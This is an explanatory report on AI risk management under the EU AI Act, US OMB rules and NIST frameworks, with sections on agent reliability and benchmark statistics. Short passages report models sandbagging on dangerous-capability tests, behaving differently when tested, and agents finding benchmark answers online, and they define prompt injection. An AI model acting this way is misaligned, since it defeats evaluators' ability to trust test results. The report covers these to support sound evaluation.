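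Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on what it is used for. Annex III of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. According to the Act's *Recital 58*, this is because applicants typically depend on the benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority. The European Commission's examples of systems outside this category include one that uses anonymised data to match people to services and pre-fill their applications, and one that only recommends which official should assess an application.

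By the same reasoning, the website chatbot should fall outside the category, while the version that recommends approvals falls inside it. A chatbot that asked for a visitor's income and replied that they did not qualify would be a harder case, because that looks like an evaluation of eligibility even though the visitor could still apply. An office that repurposes a vendor's chatbot in this way may also legally become its provider and take on the duties in Article 9.

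None of those duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules for uses such as benefits eligibility were due to start. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Date | What begins to apply | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
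| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions | Applies |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Applies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules that apply | Applies |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added by the Omnibus, and a transparency duty for some older generative systems | Applies |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including benefits eligibility | Does not apply yet |
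| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Does not apply yet |

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the officially recognised ("harmonised") standards that give providers a presumption of conformity. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

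Developers of general-purpose models already have duties, and they can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet them. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, it does not bring the same presumption of conformity. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories set their own criteria for accepting systemic risk. A developer that follows the chapter considers how people might misuse the model at scale. It would learn nothing about the benefits office's callers, so the Code does not replace an assessment by the deployer.

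### US federal agencies

The main US rules in this area cover the federal government's own use of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued them in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-25-21. AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*.

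For such uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and complete an impact assessment that considers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties (ML Strategies, 2025). An agency must safely stop using AI that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that the agency must publish any waiver and report it to OMB.

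Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them and found that some had met the requirements, some had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some of the reclassifications may have been honest corrections, but moving a system out of the high-impact category is also the easiest way to meet the deadline. OMB does not appear to have withdrawn the memorandum, so federal agencies should treat it as still in force.

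A federal benefits agency would have to follow these practices before letting the chatbot recommend refusals. The website version probably would not count as high-impact, since no official bases a decision on its answers. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to state and county offices, which run much of American public assistance.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

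None of these frameworks could have given the benefits office its 2% limit. NIST explicitly declines to prescribe a risk tolerance. Article 9 of the AI Act requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" and gives no number.

There are good reasons to leave the risk limit open. A single limit could not suit both a rent chatbot and a surgical robot, or even the two versions of the chatbot. The right limit also depends on the alternative. If callers used to wait 50 minutes and got a misleading answer 3% of the time, a chatbot with a 1% error rate would be an improvement. NIST notes that tolerances change over time and that people still disagree about how to weigh harms against costs and benefits. It also acknowledges that a risk management framework may be hard to apply where organisations cannot yet settle on a tolerance.

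An organisation can then approve its own risk, which creates a conflict of interest. The benefits office wants the chatbot, sets the limit, runs the test and signs the form. When the Vietnamese version scores 5% and exceeds the limit, the office can fix the chatbot or raise the limit to 7%. Applicants bear the harm, and the office may even save money when an eligible family does not apply.

Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations often systematically underestimate risk, that incentives favour new functions over safety work, and that staff can end up doing risk management for its own sake. One of their cases is the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Both operators and regulators discounted the warning incidents, so outside oversight does not always help.

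NIST's framework has some protections, but they are weaker than they look. Measure 1.3 provides for consulting users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organization that tolerates more risk has less reason to consult the people who would bear it.

Defenders of NIST's approach can reply that existing laws and sector rules come first, and that an organisation defines its own "reasonable" risk tolerance only where there are none. This is a good answer for a hospital or a bank, but much less helpful for the website chatbot, which probably falls outside both the EU's high-risk category and the US memorandum.

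A written tolerance can also make abuse easier to detect for anyone who can see it. If the office recorded 2% in March and raised it to 7% in June after a bad test, an auditor or journalist could ask why. NIST's framework calls for documenting the tolerance but not for publishing it, so outsiders may never see either figure.

NIST also sets one limit of its own by calling for a stop when there are severe harms or catastrophic risks. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) build on this in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They treat thresholds for unacceptable risk as a minimum expectation for developers of large models and want developers to check them before each major stage of development or investment. These checks make it harder to exceed a limit without noticing, but the developer still chooses the limit.

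The conflict of interest raised in the objection is real, but a universal number would not remove it. Letting someone outside the organisation reject its judgement would help more. The main advantage of the AI Act's approach is that, once the high-risk rules apply, a regulator can disagree with the provider's initial judgement of the residual risk and order changes. The benefits office could get some of the same protection now by agreeing its limit with a tenants' organisation before the test, publishing that limit, and explaining any later change.

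## What is measured: trustworthiness characteristics and generative AI risks

The benefits office's 2% limit covers only answers that mislead eligible people. A chatbot could meet that limit and still reveal one applicant's income to another, or stop working when the office redesigns its website. To help organisations identify other problems like these, NIST's framework lists seven qualities of a trustworthy system, and its profile for generative AI lists twelve risks.

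### The seven characteristics

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third chapter of the framework, defines the characteristics, often in the words of ISO standards. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually cited as NIST AI 600-1, suggests more specific checks. The table pairs each characteristic with one measure the benefits office could use and one way the result could mislead it.

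| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Suits its intended use and performs as required, for a given time and under given conditions | Share of correct answers to real callers' questions | One try per question does not show whether tomorrow's answer will be the same |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Time between a dangerous fault and someone switching the chatbot off | The clock starts only when someone notices the fault |
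| Secure and resilient | Keeps out unauthorised users, withstands unexpected events and fails gracefully | Number of unauthorised access attempts | The number also falls when attackers get better at hiding |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results | Share of test users who understand how to report a mistake | Reporting is useless if nobody has the power to correct the mistake |
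| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | Users' ratings of how clear the explanations are | A model can give a clear, logical explanation of a wrong answer |
| Privacy-enhanced | Protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | How often testers can extract personal details from the training data | A model can infer private facts that were never in that data |
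| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Addresses discrimination and unequal treatment | Difference in error rates between language groups | Equal error rates leave out people who cannot use the chatbot at all |

Transparency, explainability and interpretability are easy to confuse. NIST associates transparency with what happened, explainability with how a decision was made, and interpretability with why it was made. Suppose the chatbot recommends refusing an application. A log entry with the recommendation and the time shows what happened. An account of how the model combined the payslip figures shows how it reached the recommendation. The applicant needs to know why it recommended refusal, which is that her income was above the limit.

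Bias can also arise from several sources, even without prejudice. NIST distinguishes systemic bias (the office prints its forms only in English), computational and statistical bias (the test data contain few questions in Vietnamese) and human-cognitive bias (a busy caseworker accepts whatever the chatbot recommends). Testing the model alone could reveal only some of these biases.

### Why "valid and reliable" is the base

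NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and shows it as the base for the other characteristics in its diagram, because systems that are inaccurate, unreliable or poorly suited to settings beyond their training create and increase risk. "Accountable and transparent" runs alongside the others because it relates to all of them.

There is also a practical reason, which is that a test of any other quality shows only what the system did during the test. If the chatbot withholds an applicant's address when a tester asks for it one way but reveals it when a visitor words the request differently, the office has learned very little from the privacy test the chatbot passed.

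Meeting one necessary condition does not make a system trustworthy, and NIST gives accurate but opaque systems as an example of an undesirable result. It also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but notes that all seven characteristics rarely apply in one setting. The sensible reading is that a weakness counts only when it matters in the context of use. For example, poor privacy protection would not count against a weather chatbot that never received any personal data.

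### Accuracy without reliability

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to NIST's draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. The researchers object that current benchmark tests measure accuracy almost exclusively, although NIST's own framework treats reliability as part of the base for trustworthiness. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times and calculating twelve metrics. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally.

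One of the group's examples is an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. Suppose agent A completes the same 70 tasks out of 100 on every run, while agent B has a 70% chance of completing each task on each run. Their average accuracy is the same. The office could give its staff the 30 tasks that A always fails, but it would not know in advance which tasks B would fail. B has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of completing a particular task five times in a row.

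The group calls this difference "outcome consistency" and scores it for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.16. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

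Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Robustness is how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The overall reliability score is the average of these three. The group measures safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Safety here means only how often an agent breaks set rules and how serious the consequences are.

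The final version of the research, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers 15 models and two benchmarks. One has 165 general assistant tasks and the other has 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers also corrected a mistake that was in the preprint behind the comment to NIST. The old formula gave a consistency score of zero to every task on which an agent was less than perfectly consistent, so agents looked more erratic than they were. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, some agents had also found the benchmark's answers online, and the group blocked the routes it found. The general trend held after these corrections. Four of the 15 agents illustrate the pattern:

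| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The agent with 27.6% accuracy is more reliable overall than the one with 52.8%, but the most accurate agents are also among the most reliable, so accuracy and reliability are related. The overall reliability score does not show that the 15 agents differ more in predictability (0.43 to 0.84) than in consistency (0.69 to 0.84).

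Most agents handled failed tools well, but some had trouble with simple rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This is a concern for a benefits office, because its visitors will not phrase their questions the way its testers did.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks are a narrow sample of real work and that a different agent set-up might give different results. The newest models they tested date from mid-2026. Their study is good evidence that measuring accuracy is not a substitute for measuring reliability, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how a particular product will behave in a particular office.

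How reliable a system needs to be depends on who sees its output first. In the Princeton group's other example, an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate when its output is final. The website chatbot answers visitors directly, so nobody can catch its mistakes before visitors see them.

### Two trade-offs

Improving one characteristic can make another worse. According to NIST, techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. Suppose the benefits office wants to know, for each language, how many applicants leave their forms unfinished. To protect individuals, it adds a random number between −10 and 10 to each count before its staff see it.

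| Applicants' language | Applicants | Unfinished forms | True rate | Rate after adding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 19.5% to 20.5% |
| Khmer | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0% to 45% |

The noise barely affects the English figure but makes the Khmer figure useless. If the office only wants to plan next month's staffing, this doesn't matter. If it wants to find out whether Khmer speakers are getting worse help, it needs the exact count and could let only two analysts see it. A shelter for people fleeing violent partners might reasonably keep the noise, because exposing one resident could be worse than having no statistic.

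The other trade-off is between accuracy and interpretability. Suppose the office can use either of two tools to decide applications from 1,000 eligible people. A simple checklist wrongly refuses 60 of them, but each refusal letter names the rule the applicant failed. 45 people use that information to win on appeal, which leaves 15 without help. A more complex model wrongly refuses only 30, but it gives no usable reason, so just 6 win on appeal, which leaves 24 without help.

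The checklist is less accurate, but it does less harm here because people can correct its mistakes by appealing. If fewer than 60% of the people it wrongly refused won on appeal, the complex model would be the better choice. The complex model would also be better for deciding which files to open first, where a mistake delays a file by a day and nobody needs to appeal.

Tests can measure how large a trade-off is, but NIST points out that the choice of how to handle it depends on the values at stake in the setting. NIST wants organisations to make that choice openly and be able to justify it.

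### The twelve risks of generative AI

The seven characteristics apply to any AI system. The generative AI profile, published in July 2024, starts from harms instead. A footnote suggests one way to group its twelve risks: failures of the technology, misuse by people, and effects on society. Some risks belong in more than one group, and data privacy appears in all three.

Five risks can arise without any ill intent:

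- **Confabulation** is false content that a system presents with confidence. Many people call it hallucination.
- **Dangerous, violent or hateful content** includes threats and advice to harm oneself.
- **Data privacy** covers personal details that a model leaks, or works out by combining scattered facts.
- **Harmful bias or homogenization** covers worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform. Models that learn too heavily from AI-generated text can lose variety, a problem known as model collapse.
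- **Value chain and component integration** concerns data, models and software from other suppliers, whose flaws a buyer may be unable to trace.

Another five depend more on what people do with the system:

- **CBRN information or capabilities** means easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Information integrity** concerns false or misleading content on a large scale. NIST's example is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market.
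- **Information security** covers help for hackers and also attacks on the AI system itself. In prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read.
- **Obscene, degrading or abusive content** includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.
- **Human-AI configuration** covers relying on a system too much, becoming emotionally entangled with it, or avoiding a useful one for no good reason. NIST's footnote places it under misuse, which is an odd label for a tired caseworker who trusts the chatbot too much.

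The remaining two are **environmental impacts**, such as the energy that training consumes, and **intellectual property**, such as output that copies protected work.

Some of the evidence in the profile is dated. In 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave people little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did. That finding applies to the models of that time, which is one reason for NIST's newer draft on measuring uplift. The White House's instruction to remove misinformation and climate change from the main framework could affect the profile if NIST applied it there, since both topics are on this list.

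### How the profile sorts risks and links them to actions

NIST says that risks can vary by lifecycle stage (design, development, deployment, operation or decommissioning), scope (a single model or system, one application, or a whole "ecosystem" of organisations) and time scale (sudden or gradual). It does not assign a fixed stage, scope or time scale to each of the twelve risks, because these depend on the system and how it is used.

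If the benefits office's chatbot invents a filing deadline, the risk arises in operation, concerns one application and could hurt a family within days. If every housing agency in the country used the same model, they might all give the same wrong deadline at once. NIST calls repeated reliance on one model an "algorithmic monoculture". The office could fix its own chatbot but could do little about which models other agencies use.

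The profile also links each risk to the trustworthiness characteristics it affects. These links are a reminder of what to test, but they do little to narrow the choice, because ten of the twelve risks are linked to "safe" and one, value chain and component integration, is linked to all seven characteristics.

The suggested actions are more useful. Each has a code showing its place in the framework. For example, MS-2.5-003 is the third action under Measure 2.5, and a tag links it to confabulation. NIST doesn't expect every organisation to carry out every action, since developers and deployers have different jobs.

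### Following confabulation from definition to metric

NIST's definition of confabulation covers false statements as well as output that departs from the user's request or contradicts the system's earlier output. NIST attributes the problem to the fact that generative models predict likely text, which is sometimes false. The risk arises when people believe the text and act on it.

Several actions apply to this risk. Before release, the benefits office would set a minimum standard for approving the chatbot (GV-1.3-002) and avoid drawing broad conclusions from a few good answers (MS-2.5-001). It would verify the sources the chatbot cites before release and during use (MS-2.5-003). It would check that its metric measures the quality it cares about (MS-2.13-001) and observe the chatbot in real use (MS-4.2-002).

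None of these actions comes with a formula, so the office has to design its own metric. For example, it could tell the chatbot to cite one rule in every answer and then check 300 answers.

| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Cites a real rule that supports the answer | 230 |
| Cites a real rule that does not support the answer | 15 |
| Cites a rule that does not exist | 5 |
| Cites nothing | 50 |

If the office checks only whether the cited rules exist, it will find a fault in 5 of the 250 answers with a citation, or 2%. If it also reads the rules, it will find a fault in 20, or 8%. Both figures leave out the 50 answers without a citation, so a chatbot could improve its score by citing less often. A better metric would be the share of all 300 answers that contain a confident false statement.

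Caseworkers would have to judge that by hand, and they may disagree, so two of them should mark the same sample independently. If they disagree on one answer in ten, an apparent improvement from 8% to 6% may only reflect who marked the answers. The office would still need to find out whether visitors believe the false answers, which is the part of NIST's definition of the risk that checking citations cannot measure.

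### Guidance for more advanced models

The generative AI profile leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems because NIST limited it to risks that already had an evidence base. Two other documents are for developers of powerful models.

NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or AI 800-1, covers only deliberate misuse. A foundation model is a large model that other products are built on, and "dual-use" means that it could be used for harmful purposes as well as useful ones. The guidance is for developers, which makes sense because the benefits office cannot find out whether its vendor's model could help someone make a weapon. NIST last updated *Guidelines* (2024), the web page for this work, in January 2025. The page lists a second public draft, with comments due by 15 March 2025, but no final version.

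The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues covers a wider range of risks: misuse, failures that strike many systems at once, models that can manipulate or deceive people, and the loss of human understanding and control of a system in use. The January 2025 version says more about "sandbagging", in which a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous capabilities, and about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which could include the fact that someone is testing it. Both threaten every measure in this section, because a model that behaves differently under test can earn a good score that is weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

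Barrett and colleagues want developers to track important risks even when nobody can measure them yet. They also propose dividing the work so that each organisation takes on the tasks for which it has the necessary information or ability, or much more of it than others in the supply chain. The vendor would then test for weapons knowledge, and the benefits office would test the answers about rent.

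The Berkeley profile does not give all the guidance a particular industry needs, and it lists AI agents among the topics for future versions.

### A version for the financial sector

In 2026 the US Treasury released a framework for banks and other financial firms, along with a shared vocabulary of AI terms. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the partnership behind the framework as calling it "industry-led" and based on work with more than 100 financial institutions. The framework follows the structure of NIST's and adds 230 control objectives, an average of more than three for each of NIST's 72 subcategories. Control objectives are specific results that a firm's precautions should achieve.

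A firm starts with a questionnaire on how far it has adopted AI. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, the controls are sorted by stage of adoption, so a firm can add more as its use grows. A small bank that uses AI to summarise meetings could begin with fewer controls than a lender that uses it throughout its business.

KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* describes a matrix that links the control objectives to statements of risk and principles of trustworthy AI. The generative AI profile has similar links, but the financial version is closer to something an auditor could inspect. According to the law firm Lowenstein, many of the controls correspond to particular system behaviours, named owners and documents that should stand up to an audit. It adds that state regulators look to such guidance to learn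 what good practice is.

The banks' involvement has probably made the controls more practical. It also means that the banks helped set the framework's standards for their own conduct, much as the benefits office sets its own risk limit.

### Do lists of risks mislead?

*Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluations based on existing lists of risks are inherently limited. According to the paper, the effects of generative AI on society are specific to an application and its context, have no common scale, and depend on who holds power. A list with twelve entries therefore should not be read as twelve separate problems that an evaluator can score and compare. The paper also finds that evaluations rarely explain explicitly how harm arises between a system, people and social structures.

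The benefits office example shows why this objection is serious. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a Vietnamese-speaking mother that people with part-time jobs cannot get rent assistance. She believes it, does not apply, and is later evicted. The wrong answer is a confabulation, and also a case of harmful bias because the Vietnamese version makes more errors. Her over-reliance on the chatbot belongs under human-AI configuration, and there is perhaps a flaw in the vendor's model, which belongs under value chain. Four teams could each record a minor problem without any of them recording the eviction.

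The risks are also hard to compare. If the office rated every risk from 1 to 5 and added up the ratings, it would treat a leaked address and a lost home as amounts of the same thing. The office would also choose the ratings, although the mother bears the loss and has no other agency to turn to.

NIST acknowledges in its profile that some risks cut across its groups and that excessive trust in automation can make confabulation worse. Lists also help people notice risks they would otherwise forget. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares 15 categories of risk from AI agents at work with ten existing classifications. Nine of the ten fully cover discriminatory outcomes and seven cover physical risks, but coverage is poor for organisational risks and for risks from the way agents carry out tasks. This supports the complaint that general lists miss what matters in a particular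 setting, though the gap was visible only because people had written their categories down.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes listing harms separately from their sources. NIST's profile mixes the two, as it includes both value chain problems, which are a source of harm, and environmental damage, which is a harm. With separate lists, the office could describe the mother's case as one chain of events. The vendor's model handles Vietnamese poorly, so the chatbot invents a rule. The 50-minute telephone queue keeps her from checking it, so she does not apply and falls behind on the rent. The office could take a different precaution at each step, and shortening the queue might help more than improving the model.

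This does not give harms a common scale, and probably nothing can. The office has a limited budget, so it still has to choose between, say, preventing leaks and correcting bad advice. If it refused to compare the two, it would still be making that choice, but less openly. It would do better to report each harm in its own units, such as 20 families without assistance or 5 leaked addresses, and ask the people who might suffer those harms which it should deal with first.

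## Benchmark validity: what a test score shows about a system in use

The benefits office will probably look for a benchmark for whichever harm it decides to deal with first. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and vendors like to quote their scores, but working out what a score shows is harder. NIST writes that many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, much less whether the measurements are valid.

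### Construct validity, external validity and reliability

A construct is a quality that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as the ability to explain housing rules. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures that quality and not something else. External validity is the extent to which test results hold in real conditions. Both definitions follow the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which adds that the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

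Suppose a vendor advertises that its chatbot scores 90% on a multiple-choice quiz about rent assistance. If the right option is usually the longest one, and the chatbot tends to pick the longest, the quiz has poor construct validity as a test of knowledge of the rules. If the chatbot can apply the rules correctly but real visitors type incomplete questions on their phones, the quiz has poor external validity because its questions are unlike the ones the chatbot gets in use. In both cases the chatbot might still score 90% every time, because a test can be reliable (give consistent results) without having either kind of validity.

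"Valid" therefore describes a conclusion that someone draws from a test, whereas in NIST's list of trustworthiness characteristics it describes a system.

Small scoring details can damage construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language model benchmarks, recommends that a test measure the intended phenomenon and nothing else. For example, if the scoring program accepts "30 days" but rejects "one month", the score partly measures formatting.

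### The three stages of NIST's draft

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary guidance, mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST had not published a final version by early December. NIST's November draft guideline on uplift is a separate document.

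The first stage is to define the objective and choose benchmarks. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, explains that evaluators should write down what they want to measure (the construct) and how they will use the results, then record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy. The benefits office wants to know whether its chatbot explains the rent rules correctly, so a general knowledge benchmark would be a weak proxy. The objective also determines which statistic matters. Princeton University researchers, who want reliability added as an objective, quote a statement in the draft that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour.

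The second stage is to design the test procedure, run it, track the results and look for bugs. The design should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and keep costs under control, and these aims can conflict. Smith singles out internet access, because a model that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers. But if the office's chatbot will search the web, switching search off makes the test less realistic. The office could instead leave search on, block pages that contain the answers, and read the chatbot's search records.

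In the third stage, evaluators analyse the results, share the details and make qualified claims. The office could defend the claim that "the chatbot correctly answered 80% of 100 questions from English-language calls in March", with a margin of error, but "the chatbot is 80% accurate" is too broad. According to Smith, the draft treats automated benchmarks as best suited to structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers, and less suited to tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve a person working with the system.

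### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The margin of error depends on which kind of accuracy the office wants to know. A second publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

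Suppose the office asks its chatbot 100 questions ten times each, and 800 of the 1,000 answers are correct. The estimate is 80% for both kinds of accuracy, but their standard errors, which indicate how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, can differ a great deal.

If all 1,000 answers are independent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, nine of the ten attempts at each question add no information. The office then has only 100 independent results, and the standard error for generalized accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The 95% confidence interval widens from about 78–82% to 72–88%.

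Most cases lie between these extremes. Let B be the variance between questions, meaning how much the chatbot's chance of success differs from one question to the next. Let W be the variance within questions, meaning how much its answers to the same question vary. With n questions and k attempts at each:

- standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W / nk)
- standard error of generalized accuracy = √(B / n + W / nk)

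At 80% accuracy, B and W add up to 0.16.

| How the chatbot behaves | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every question (B = 0) | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Half the variance is between questions (B = W) | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Always gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong (W = 0) | 0 | 4.0 points |

In the last row, another run on the same questions would give exactly 80% again, so benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty. But a new set of 100 questions might contain, say, 15 or 27 that the chatbot cannot answer.

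More attempts at the same questions reduce only the part of the error that comes from W. In the middle row, even a million attempts at each question would leave a standard error of 2.8 points for generalized accuracy. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would give a standard error of 1.3 points in all three cases. An office that can collect 1,000 answers and wants to know about similar questions should therefore use most of them for new questions, with enough repeats to see how consistent the chatbot is.

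### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues compare averages like these with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A standard version, with one term for the language model and one for the question, is:

log(pₘᵢ / (1 − pₘᵢ)) = βₘ + uᵢ, where uᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

- **pₘᵢ** is the probability that language model m answers question i correctly on one attempt.
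- **log(pₘᵢ / (1 − pₘᵢ))** is the log-odds, which converts a probability into a number that can take any value. A probability of 50% becomes 0, and 80% becomes about 1.39.
- **βₘ** is the ability of language model m, expressed as its log-odds on a question of average difficulty.
- **uᵢ** is the effect of question i. It is positive for an easy question and negative for a hard one.
- **N(0, σ²)** is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². The larger σ² is, the more the questions differ in difficulty.

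The statistical model is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects (βₘ) with random ones (uᵢ). It treats the benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger set, so the question effects are random. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pₘᵢ over the benchmark's questions, and generalized accuracy is the average over the whole bell curve of question effects.

If βₘ is 1.39 and σ is 1, the language model has an 80% chance of answering an average question correctly, a 92% chance on a question one standard deviation easier, and a 60% chance on one that is one standard deviation harder. Its generalized accuracy is about 76%, which is below 80% because its chance of a correct answer falls more on harder questions than it rises on easier ones.

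Researchers use the same approach for other kinds of repeated data. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a random effect for each prompt to account for repeated runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes a random effect for each scientific paper under review. In one of its comparisons between a human and an AI reviewer, the p-value fell from 0.046 in a simpler analysis to below 0.001 in the mixed model. The researchers attribute such differences to the mixed model's greater statistical power, since it uses every item rather than an average for each paper.

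That power depends on assumptions. The version above assumes that question effects follow a bell curve and that a question that is hard for one language model is equally hard for the others. Analysts can check both assumptions against the data, but they cannot use the same data to check whether the benchmark left out a whole type of question. If all 100 of the office's questions came from English-speaking callers, the mixed model could produce a narrow interval that gives no information about answers in Vietnamese.

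### Results for 22 models on three benchmarks

Keller and colleagues applied these methods to simulated data and to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report* summarizes the main results.

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different confidence intervals. The common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions made the intervals much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The shortcut was valid for generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals. Two language models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A buyer who sees one vendor two points ahead of another on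 a leaderboard should therefore ask which kind of accuracy the margin of error describes.

The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide, as questions labelled "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, the benefits office should not assume that its chatbot will fail on the questions its caseworkers find hardest.

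Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why it helps to separate variance between questions from variance in repeated answers to the same question. A subset of the models tested averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models' performance differed more between questions on the penguin task, while on the logic task they were more likely to change their answers to the same question. For the penguin task, an evaluator could look for the types of table that cause errors and send those to a person. For the logic task, asking several times and comparing the answers might help more.

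### Blind data and the AITE programme

None of these statistics can detect that a language model saw the questions during training. This problem, known as contamination, can raise a score without any improvement in ability. On 24 July 2026 NIST (2026) published a road map for AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps its test data secret. Organisations can supply data and a task, or submit a model for NIST to test. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests:

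| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images for the control of quantum dots, tiny devices that confine single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking images of variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms, with a weight for each. Choosing the weights is partly a judgement about context. An operator working alone in a control room may find frequent false alarms intolerable, while a larger team might accept them to miss fewer fires.

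AITE launched with results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests. Secret data make contamination much less likely, a neutral tester means that vendors do not score their own models, and common data and scoring make comparisons fairer. But a secret test can still measure the wrong construct, and success on 3,000 images does not show that a model will work on images from a different city's cameras at night. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, although some generalisation may become possible once there are many datasets.

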